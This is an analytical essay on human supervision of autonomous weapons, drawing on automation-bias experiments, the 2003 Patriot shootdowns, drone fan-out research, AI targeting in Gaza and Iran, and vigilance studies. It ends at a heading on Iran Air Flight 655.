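Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by their shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. They randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had completed extensive testing and training, and whether its opinion was right.

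People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. Participants who had classified every practice aircraft correctly also changed their answers less often than those who had got them all wrong (18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent).

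These figures measure switching, which is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. The fall at the top of the scale is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

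| | West Point cadets | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Trials in which they followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials in which they rejected correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice (automation bias) less than half as often, but they were just as likely to reject good advice (disuse).

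It is harder to say what protected the cadets. The public's practice score was close to chance, and people who are guessing have little to lose by taking advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. But the cadets had volunteered for the study and took part three years after the public, when AI tools were much more familiar. West Point's training may explain the result, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but testing this properly would require training some cadets and not others.

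The design also doesn't test failure to intervene, which is the error that matters most under supervised autonomy. Participants had to change an answer to follow bad advice, whereas a supervisor accepts a bad classification by doing nothing. The cadets' low error rate therefore might not carry over to supervising a weapon.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described testing as unfinished. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration, although in the experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was correct. The cadets responded sensibly to what the researchers told them about the system, but doing so helps only if the description is true.

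Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs push users to check the output for themselves. On-screen explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Amoroso and Tamburrini's requirement that operators receive an explanation of why a weapon is about to act could therefore backfire. A camera image that the supervisor can compare with the target profile would probably be more useful than a reassuring sentence.

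### Patriot before the war

The best-documented case of misplaced trust in a supervised weapon comes from Patriot. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the system since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains that Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, which is a form of supervised autonomy.

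Patriot's engineers had adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where misidentification was much more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, the official guidance was not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for operators to manage each step of an interception.

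According to Hawley, the Army trusted the automatic mode too much after that war, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. It then gave operators less training and used less experienced crews. Hawley warned of trouble in a 1992 paper, but the people responsible for the system and its training did not act on it.

### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British inquiry's findings on how a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado on the night of 22 March 2003. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, and the Patriot crew nearby was watching for ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at the battery. The battery sent the electronic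 signal that prompts friendly aircraft to identify themselves and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

The software had classified the aircraft partly by its flight path. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

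The software already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria. The crew probably saw the missing reply as confirming the threat, so they may have thought they had more independent evidence than they did. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power, that its own crew did not know about. The Defense Science Board later noted that the encrypted identification system had also performed badly in many training exercises. An operator who knew this would have treated a missing reply as weak evidence.

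The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, which made them less likely to hesitate. The operators had completed their training, but it focused on generic threats and gave little attention to threats specific to Iraq or to recognising false alarms. The British inquiry concluded that a delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

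The inquiry identified eight groups of contributory factors, one of which was training. The battery's communications equipment, for example, was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The American investigation found that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence, had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

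### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. On 2 April, while this arrangement was in place, a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Published accounts of what happened differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported the conclusions of US Central Command, which ran the war. Central Command found that one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also designated the jet's path as a missile track. A second battery then made the same mistake and judged that it was itself the target. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the jet was a missile, and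 the command centre ordered a launch.

Hawley attributes the alarm to a false missile track caused by radar interference. The officer in charge at the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so making a launcher ready allowed it to fire at once. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18 instead.

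If Central Command's account is correct, the operators needed to know that two batteries of the same type can make the same error, so agreement between them is weak evidence. If Hawley's is correct, the officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. Commanders had just introduced the standby arrangement, which turned an order to prepare into an order to fire, so drills learned before the war could not have covered it.

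Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because it believed there was enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair and an example of hindsight bias. Central Command, however, announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### What changed afterwards

The Defense Science Board counted eight of Patriot's nine engagements with ballistic missiles in 2003 as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But American batteries fired at only one supposed anti-radiation missile, which was actually the Tornado. Patriot's success against ballistic missiles gave crews little reason to trust its classification of anti-radiation missiles.

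The Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation and its training would have suited a heavy missile attack but did not suit a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, with changes to the software, displays and training. The Army's own inquiry more bluntly criticised a "blind faith in technology" and training that favoured rote drills over critical thinking, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011).

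Hawley's team described the crews' behaviour as automation bias but did not put most of the blame on them, because they had done what the Army taught them to do. Kahn and colleagues place the fault with the organisation if it wrote procedures instructing operators to trust a system more than it deserves. Teaching operators about automation bias would do little if they are also trained to fire early.

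The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement. Instructors began to use incidents like those of 2003 in their teaching and to show trainees how to question the system's classifications. In 2017, Hawley still judged the training too short for such a complex job.

The Air Force overcorrected in 2003. After the second shootdown, it forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain that approval, so in Hawley's view the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, and the harm this disuse could have caused never occurred.

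### How war wears training away

Skilled supervisors take a long time to train. In the *Armed Forces Journal* article, Hawley cites research indicating that operators of systems like Patriot need several years of full-time work just to become competent. An army that is expanding quickly or replacing casualties cannot wait that long. It can shorten the course, or it can deploy half-trained operators and hope that they learn on the job.

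Staff turnover then removes much of the skill that crews do acquire. Hawley's team found that people moved through Patriot units very quickly, partly because the Army was fighting two wars. But much of the turnover came from the Army's ordinary personnel system, which made it difficult to keep operators in one job even in peacetime.

Updates make even an experienced operator's knowledge out of date. Patriot received several major upgrades after 1988, and the Pentagon's director of operational testing reported after a later trial that the system had come to require more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley's team found that design changes made for safety, to strengthen operators' control, also created a need for more training because they altered how crews used the system.

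The Navy has had similar trouble. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. Ding quotes the Navy's review, which found that designers tended to add automation without considering its effect on operators who were used to older equipment. Operators can at least see when navigation controls have changed, but if a weapon recognises targets by machine learning, a software update may correct some errors and introduce others while the screen looks the same. A supervisor who has learned that the old version confused tractors with tanks might keep watching for that mistake while the new version misclassifies ambulances.

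Crews also see few examples of the failures they are supposed to catch. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during some 41,000 sorties, so nearly every operator could go through the war without meeting such an error. Exercises may not provide this experience either. Rebecca Slayton, cited by Ding, has shown that missile defence systems need very different software settings in field tests and in real use, so a crew can become familiar with behaviour that it will not see in combat. Long uneventful watches also dull attention, which makes rare errors easier to miss.

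### What practice and certification can restore

Defenders of supervised weapons can argue that most of these problems come from poor management. Trainees can face a hundred false alarms a week in simulators, certification can keep unprepared people away from the controls, and retraining can follow each update. Some organisations already maintain high standards in dangerous work. Hawley's examples include air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, where people stay wary of small errors. Several of these organisations had to build subcultures that often put them at odds with their parent services, and Hawley did not think Army air defence units had done so.

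Some direct evidence comes from Patriot crews. Hawley's team and the Army's air defence school designed a course around deliberate practice (repeated work on difficult cases with expert instructors). They tried it with soldiers from an operational unit, and Hawley calls the results positive on every criterion but gives no figures. The Army then made it possible for units to acquire the extra training equipment but did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important.

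Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017), in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, built and tested a cheaper tool, a desktop program that gave soldiers ambiguous air defence problems in an imaginary campaign in the south-eastern United States. The program used only unclassified information and did not reproduce Patriot's sensitive functions. Soldiers at Fort Bragg reported statistically significant improvement in six of eleven areas of skill and smaller gains in the other five. The result suggests that soldiers can practise usefully without an exact copy of the weapon. But the soldiers rated their own skills, and people who overestimate a machine may also overestimate what they have learned about it.

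These trials give good reason to think that training helps, but they do not show that a trained supervisor will catch a rare error in combat. Hawley wrote in 2017 that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred when the Army tested new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the test script and operators met situations they had not practised. Simulator training has the same weakness, because instructors can rehearse only the failures that somebody has thought of.

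Training also cannot make up for every fault in the equipment. Hawley told Ding that user tests had found that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Ding argues that this is common in military software because developers usually hear from operators only when the design is nearly finished. Involving operators earlier would leave fewer faults for training to make up for.

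The usefulness of certification depends on the test. Patriot crews also had to qualify before 2003, but instructors judged them largely on whether they carried out drills correctly. A better test would mix false alarms with real threats, without warning, and count both the wrong targets a supervisor let through and the right ones they stopped. Counting only the wrong targets let through would reward a supervisor who stopped everything.

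The certificate should also be suspended whenever an update changes how the weapon classifies targets, until the supervisor has practised with the new version. This would be manageable in peacetime, but in war a commander might have to choose between taking a crew off duty to retrain and letting it supervise software it no longer understands. The commander could also briefly delay the update, which is sensible if the old version's faults are familiar and the enemy has not learned to exploit them.

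## Time to examine the scene

Even a well-trained supervisor needs time to stop an attack. The supervisor has to notice that something needs attention, look at the scene, judge whether the attack is lawful and press a control, and the order then has to reach the weapon. In its 2019 report, the ICRC doubted that supervision means much unless all of this can happen before the weapon fires.

### A time budget

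A supervisor can stop an attack only if:

notice + look + judge + act + transmit < time before impact

Suppose, using invented figures, that a drone selects a vehicle 600 metres away and flies towards it at 30 metres per second, so that it will hit in 20 seconds. The supervisor takes 3 seconds to notice the alert, 8 to look at the vehicle and its surroundings, 10 to judge whether the attack is lawful and 1 to press the button. The radio link takes another second. That makes 23 seconds, so the order to stop arrives three seconds after the explosion, even though nobody has been careless.

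An earlier warning or a slower drone would change the result:

| Illustrative case | Time before impact | Time needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning at 600 metres, 30 metres per second | 20 seconds | 23 seconds | 3 seconds too late |
| Warning at 900 metres, 30 metres per second | 30 seconds | 23 seconds | 7 seconds to spare |
| Warning at 600 metres, 20 metres per second | 30 seconds | 23 seconds | 7 seconds to spare |

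The supervisor must decide a little before impact, because a diving drone needs a moment to turn away. Jamming can also slow or cut the link. If the supervisor takes 23 seconds on average, about half of the decisions will come too late when a weapon allows exactly 23 seconds. Designers therefore need to know how long slow decisions take as well as typical ones.

A supervisor who is alerted when the weapon selects its target doesn't always have the whole flight to decide. If a soldier surrenders when the drone is 300 metres away, only 10 seconds remain. A supervisor who has been watching that soldier for a minute has already examined most of the scene and may recognise raised hands almost at once, but one who has just switched from another drone's camera has to examine all of it. The time a supervisor needs therefore depends heavily on how many weapons they are watching.

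### One supervisor, several weapons

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can effectively operate the "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with it. (Olsen and Goodrich prefer "interaction effort", since most of the work is mental and hard to time.) A robot with 60 seconds of neglect time and 15 of interaction time takes up 15 seconds in every 75, or a fifth of a person's attention, so one person can operate five:

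fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5

This is an ideal limit, because it treats the robots as if they took turns and the person as if they always knew which one needed help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected it by adding waiting time. A drone may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't realised that it needs attention. The second kind of delay can last from seconds to minutes. If waiting averages 15 seconds, the fan-out falls from five to three:

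fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1 = 60 ÷ (15 + 15) + 1 = 3

Cummings and Mitchell used a simulation in which each operator supervised four drones attacking enemy air defences against deadlines. When they included the time drones spent waiting for the operator, the predicted number of drones one person could control fell by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators lost situational awareness. They also examined "management by exception", in which the automation acts unless the operator steps in, as under supervised autonomy. This should remove most of the queue for the operator's attention, but predicted capacity still fell by 36 per cent because operators were slow to realise that a drone needed them.

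Even the corrected formula gives only an upper limit. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance became significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In the example without waiting, five robots would keep a person busy all the time and four would keep the person busy 80 per cent of the time, so three is again the most the person could operate comfortably.

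Fan-out is also an average, but a supervisor has to meet the deadline for every attack. Suppose ten munitions each begin one attack at a random moment during a ten-minute mission. Each munition hits 20 seconds after beginning its attack, and a quick supervisor needs 15 seconds to check it. The checks fill only a quarter of the ten minutes, but there is about an 80 per cent chance that two of the attacks will begin less than ten seconds apart. If they do, at least one munition will hit before the supervisor has finished checking it.

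Surroundings also affect how many munitions one person can supervise. Olsen and Goodrich explain that neglect time gets shorter as a robot's task becomes more complex, such as when it faces more obstacles. Someone who can supervise four over open desert might manage only one over a town, where more people and vehicles come into view and each needs a longer look.

### What the trials measured

Most measurements of how many machines one person can control come from unarmed robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood found the benefit of adding simulated robots to a search task levelled off at about eight per person. They expected the limit to depend heavily on the task. In earlier simulations listed by Cummings and Mitchell, operators controlled between one and twelve aircraft, depending on how automated the aircraft were.

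*FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality display for supervising drone fleets, used timings from three pilot studies to decide how many drones to give each person. Taking manual control after a collision warning or a loss of GPS took about 38 seconds, and planning a new route took about 51. Each drone needed attention roughly every 263 seconds, though half the time this was for a take-off, which needed only about 5 seconds. These figures imply a fan-out of roughly nine to twelve drones per person. But an inspection drone can usually hover until its pilot is ready, while a munition diving at a target cannot. In the illustrative attack, a supervisor who took 38 seconds would be far too late.

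One person can direct far more robots by commanding them as a group. In field exercises for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one operator directed more than 100 ground and aerial robots at a mock town. The operator gave the swarm tactics, such as surrounding a building, instead of steering each robot. Julie Adams and colleagues at Oregon State University used body sensors to estimate the operator's workload. It often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the missions succeeded.

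This is good evidence that one person can direct a hundred robots, but weak evidence that the same person could examine a hundred targets. The ICRC holds that every strike must satisfy the rules on attacks, so supervising a swarm does not relax the standard for any single strike. The ICRC also warns that complex swarms can show emergent behaviour, meaning patterns that arise from the interaction of many machines, and doubts that a commander could reasonably foresee the effects.

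Ratios of drones to people have been lower in combat. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal described a Ukrainian unit that typically used a crew of three to fly a swarm of three drones, one for reconnaissance and two carrying bombs. That is one person per drone, although the crew divided the work by role. Without the software, the unit would have needed nine people.

Armed forces and manufacturers want fewer people per drone. In January 2025 Sweden unveiled a drone swarm meant to work with ground troops, and its demonstration video shows ten quadcopters sending pictures to operators below (Gosselin-Malo, 2025, *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops*). The French company Thales has begun flight trials of a swarm with a single operator, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced progress on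 software that lets one person direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles, and an officer involved said it would cut operators' workload (Newsroom America, 2026, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*).

Software of this kind can help supervisors by taking over flying and navigation, but commanders may respond by giving each supervisor more drones until the time saved is gone. To find how many drones one person can supervise, operators could take the kind of test that would suit Patriot crews, with false alarms hidden among real threats, first with one drone and then with three, ten and thirty.

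### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known figure for how long people take to review a target comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham of Lavender, a system that used AI to mark people as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, told Abraham that early in the war officers often spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person Lavender had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, before authorising a bombing. Officers did this even though a check had found the system wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

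The Israeli military disputed this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and the military's additional restrictions.

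The two accounts conflict on what Lavender did. Both could be partly true about how officers reviewed targets, since a directive can require an independent examination that hurried officers do not carry out. The 20 seconds might also have been only one step in a longer process. But if the officers described their checks accurately, those checks could not have caught the most likely errors, because confirming that a target is a man does not protect a male civilian whom the system has wrongly marked as a fighter.

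Lavender was a decision aid, not an autonomous weapon, because it produced names and people decided whether to strike. The case is therefore evidence about hurried approval, and applies to supervised autonomy only by analogy. Supervised weapons are riskier in one respect, because they can attack unless someone intervenes, whereas an officer in Gaza who did nothing would have approved no strike.

The US delegation told the expert group in Geneva that an operator who only reflexively approves recommended strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force" (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*). The delegation was defending its preference for "judgement" over "control", but its argument applies just as well to an officer with a quota of names to get through.

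In the drone example, distance and speed set the 20-second limit. In Gaza, no weapon was already on its way while the officer read the file. If reviews were that short, it was because commanders wanted so many targets and assigned so few people to check them. They could have changed both numbers without redesigning anything.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They had help from the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. Foreign Policy In Focus's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the United States carried out 13,500 strikes in Iran and that Maven supported almost all of them. Like Lavender, Maven was a decision aid, not an autonomous weapon.

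Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor (2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*) that military operators had "exceedingly small" windows to check that their targets were legitimate, though he did not say how long they were. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September similarly warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

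A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken much longer because many people can review targets at the same time. If each review took half an hour, 63 people could check all thousand in one eight-hour shift. Planners can also review fixed targets long before a war starts. To know how carefully anyone checked these targets, outsiders would need records of who reviewed each one, for how long and with what information.

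A girls' elementary school in the city of Minab was among the sites hit on the first day. According to O'Connor, the attack killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. American officials have confirmed to several news organisations that the United States was involved, and reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published the findings of its own investigation.

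The school was a fixed target, so planners didn't need to rush to strike it before it moved. If the reports about outdated intelligence are right, more time with the same file might not have helped. Somebody would have had to use that time to get a recent picture of the site or ask an analyst who knew the area. Likewise, the 8 seconds of looking in the illustrative budget are useful only if the supervisor's screen shows what the supervisor needs to know.

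The armed forces argue that speed is an advantage and can protect lives. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, said that AI tools let leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (The Washington Institute, 2026), by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, gives other examples. Cooper also said that AI had helped cut processes from hours or days to seconds. The head of the Air Force's special operations command said it got intelligence to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of twenty or thirty minutes, which made them safer from Iranian threats.

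Faster processing can leave more time for review. If software takes seconds to prepare a file that once took an analyst four hours, the analyst can spend those four hours checking it. Commanders can instead use the time saved to strike more targets, and Feldstein says forces are using these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible. Brennan supports using AI in this way but argues that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation.

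Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is failing to check the results afterwards. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing tasks can repeat that error faster. Checking afterwards can't save the people in the first building, but it can show how often hurried reviews go wrong, which commanders need to know before deciding how long later reviews should take.

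### Designing for human speed

The simplest remedy is to build and use weapons that people can keep up with. Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, argues in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that autonomous systems may need to work "at human speed", because people could not intervene if the systems made decisions faster. The ICRC's 2019 report suggests more specifically that safeguards should guarantee that the operator is alerted and has enough time to respond before the weapon begins an attack.

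A designer could meet this requirement by having the drone in the example alert its supervisor from 900 metres, approach at 20 metres per second, or circle for ten seconds before diving. Ten munitions could attack one at a time, so that the supervisor never has two to check at once. The designer would have to set the delay by timing real crews on difficult cases and allowing for their slower decisions, because a delay based on the fastest operator's best performance would be too short for most of the others.

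Extra time helps only if the supervisor uses it to examine the scene. A bored supervisor may be slow to notice the alert, and one with automation bias may accept the weapon's choice after three seconds.

The military objection is that slowing a weapon down gives away its advantage. A drone that circles before it dives gives the enemy time to shoot it down, and a mobile target such as a missile launcher may drive off. The objection is strongest for swarms. Ten drones that arrive together can overwhelm a defence that could easily destroy them one by one. If each had to wait its turn for a 23-second check, the attack would take nearly four minutes.

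Time pressure is stronger still in air defence, the example Singapore gave in Geneva, because the enemy determines how long the defender has to respond. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers its last six kilometres in 20 seconds, and a slower interceptor would only help the attacker.

Elsewhere, how much a delay matters depends on what the weapon is for. Olsen and Goodrich illustrate this with an imaginary robot that crosses a field of rocks and trees. Driving slowly gives its operator more time to attend to other things. This is a poor strategy for crossing the field quickly, but it may be very effective for studying the rocks and trees. Similarly, a ten-second delay does an attacker little harm when the target is a parked truck that will be there all afternoon, and it may give the supervisor the time needed to see who is standing beside it.

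The war in Iran gives some reason to doubt that the benefits of speed always outweigh the harms. Feldstein argues that leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. According to O'Connor, Cooper had reportedly told officials in Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still fighting in November. This suggests that for many fixed targets, a few more hours of checking would have done little harm, though it doesn't prove that a slower campaign would have done better.

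The ICRC's legal answer to the objection applies to any weapon too fast for a person to follow. It says that the duty to take precautions may require using a slower weapon if doing so is feasible and would spare civilians. The slower weapon could be one that a person aims and fires, or another autonomous weapon that lets a person intervene quickly. The ICRC applies the same reasoning to warnings. If a weapon acts too quickly for anyone to warn civilians effectively, the law may require using another that would allow a warning.

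A slow drone that the enemy would almost certainly shoot down is hardly a practical alternative. But a commander who just prefers to finish sooner has a much weaker case for rejecting a slower drone, especially if civilians are close to the target. Between these extremes, the commander would have to weigh the likely loss of drones, or of the target, against the number of people a supervisor might save. Nobody can do that well without trials showing how often supervisors stop a bad attack when they have 10, 20 or 40 seconds.

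The argument also has a practical weakness. A commander can choose only among the available weapons, and if an army has bought only fast ones, using a slower one may not be feasible. The people who wrote the specification will then have made the decision about speed years earlier. States party to Additional Protocol I must review the legality of new weapons before adopting them. Reviewers could ask then how many seconds a supervisor will have, how many other weapons that person will be watching, and whether anyone has tested crews under those conditions.

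## A calm operator and an orderly battlefield

A supervisor can do less in twenty seconds if they have barely slept, are under rocket fire or have been watching an empty field since midnight. The same is true if the scene contains forty vehicles instead of one. A "relaxed battlefield" would provide both an operator who is rested, unthreatened and alert, and a scene that is uncluttered, slow to change and free of civilians. Either condition can easily exist without the other. Someone in a quiet cabin a thousand kilometres from the fighting may be looking at a crowded market, and a ship's crew may be in mortal danger on an almost empty sea.

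Calm also has a drawback, because people who watch a quiet scene for long stop watching it well.

### What a quiet watch does to attention

During the Second World War, British radar operators on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more German submarines as their watches went on, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps, one each second, and report whenever it skipped a step. The pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, according to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*.

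Detection accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on tank crews published by the US National Academies. Later experiments with other tasks found that at least half of the eventual loss comes in the first 15 minutes. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

Recent studies have found the same decline, though its size varies widely. In *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, which tested nearly 600 people, time on task accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in hits after allowing for other factors. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* found a much larger effect in an 18-minute experiment. People's ability to tell signals from non-signals fell by 1.09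 standard deviations, where psychologists usually call 0.8 large. It fell by only 0.40 among people who received regular feedback.

Performance declines little or not at all on some tasks. In *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*, accuracy dropped from 59 to 50 per cent over four blocks of a demanding task but stayed at about 65 per cent in an easier version. The National Academies chapter also describes experiments in which people watched 6 to 36 sources for several hours. They missed many signals throughout, but their performance barely declined.

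A weapon's supervisor probably has a harder job than Mackworth's volunteers, because people detect rare signals less reliably than frequent ones. The volunteers saw a skip every 100 seconds on average, whereas a supervisor might wait months for the weapon to choose a bad target.

Researchers still disagree about what declines during a long watch. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of work and describes three possibilities: watchers may become worse at telling signals from non-signals, become more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or look away or daydream. Reluctance would be especially dangerous under supervised autonomy, because the attack goes ahead while a supervisor who has seen something odd waits to be sure.

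Evidence on drone crews is thinner. *Hypovigilance Detection for UCAV Operators Based on a Hidden Markov Model* reports that armed drones have had 10 to 100 times the accident rate of crewed aircraft, and gives lapses in alertness as one of the main reasons. It also cites earlier studies that attributed almost 20 per cent of the accidents to bad decisions caused by human factors such as poor situational awareness and heavy workload. These figures cover only accidents, so they do not show how often an inattentive crew fails to stop an unlawful strike.

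### What restores it

In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break after the first half-hour fully restored performance. A telephone message urging the watcher to try harder did the same for a time. Telling people in advance to expect more signals after an hour, when an aircraft would enter a "danger zone", made no difference. A commander who tells a supervisor beforehand to take special care near a village may therefore achieve little, but a call when the weapon gets there might help.

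Rotating supervisors is the obvious remedy, but it takes more people. Half-hour turns with half-hour breaks need two supervisors for each post, or six over a day of eight-hour shifts, not counting replacements for the ill or wounded. Even that may be too few. In *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, people worked for three ten-minute blocks, took a break and then did a fourth, in which their sensitivity was still lower than in the first.

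Feedback is easier to provide. Software could insert simulated targets that should not be attacked into a quiet watch and tell the supervisor afterwards which ones they had missed. This would also make signals more frequent, and the National Academies chapter cites several studies in which people who had trained with frequent signals later did better even when signals were rare. But a supervisor might mistake a real surrender for a test, so the correct response to both would have to be to stop the attack.

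Devices that monitor an operator's attention are less ready for use. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* reviewed attempts to predict when controllers' attention will fail and found no model validated on live operational data.

### From boredom to overload

Too much excitement impairs attention as well. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, explain that people take in information best at a middle level of arousal, the body's general readiness to react. A drowsy person responds to too little, and an over-aroused one responds to things irrelevant to the task. A supervisor may spend five hours at low arousal and then quickly become over-aroused when the shooting starts.

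People are poorly suited to watching for infrequent signals, particularly after disrupted sleep, according to the National Academies chapter. Armies at war are short of sleep. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), written by a former Navy fighter pilot and professor of robotics, cites research showing that time pressure leads fighters to neglect relevant information. Moving the operator far from the battle removes the physical threat, but the article argues that the operator still faces time pressure and too much data.

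Switching from watching to acting adds a further delay. People who aim a weapon themselves learn about the scene as they work, such as which truck arrived last and which way the soldiers were walking. A supervisor who has left this to the machine knows mainly what it has chosen, and has to regain situational awareness before taking over. That includes working out what is likely to happen next, which takes time. For example, telling whether an aircraft is climbing requires two altitude readings a few seconds apart.

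Supervisors also usually return expecting the alert to be correct, so someone looking for a tank may well overlook a white flag. *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness*, a study of people monitoring security cameras, cites earlier research which found that what watchers are prepared to see strongly influences which unexpected things they notice.

Displays can help a supervisor catch up faster by showing what has changed in the last minute and in which direction. An alert that combines sound and image is easier to detect than one that uses either alone. If the supervisor still has to work out what is happening, the time budget should include the time that takes.

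### Iran Air Flight 655

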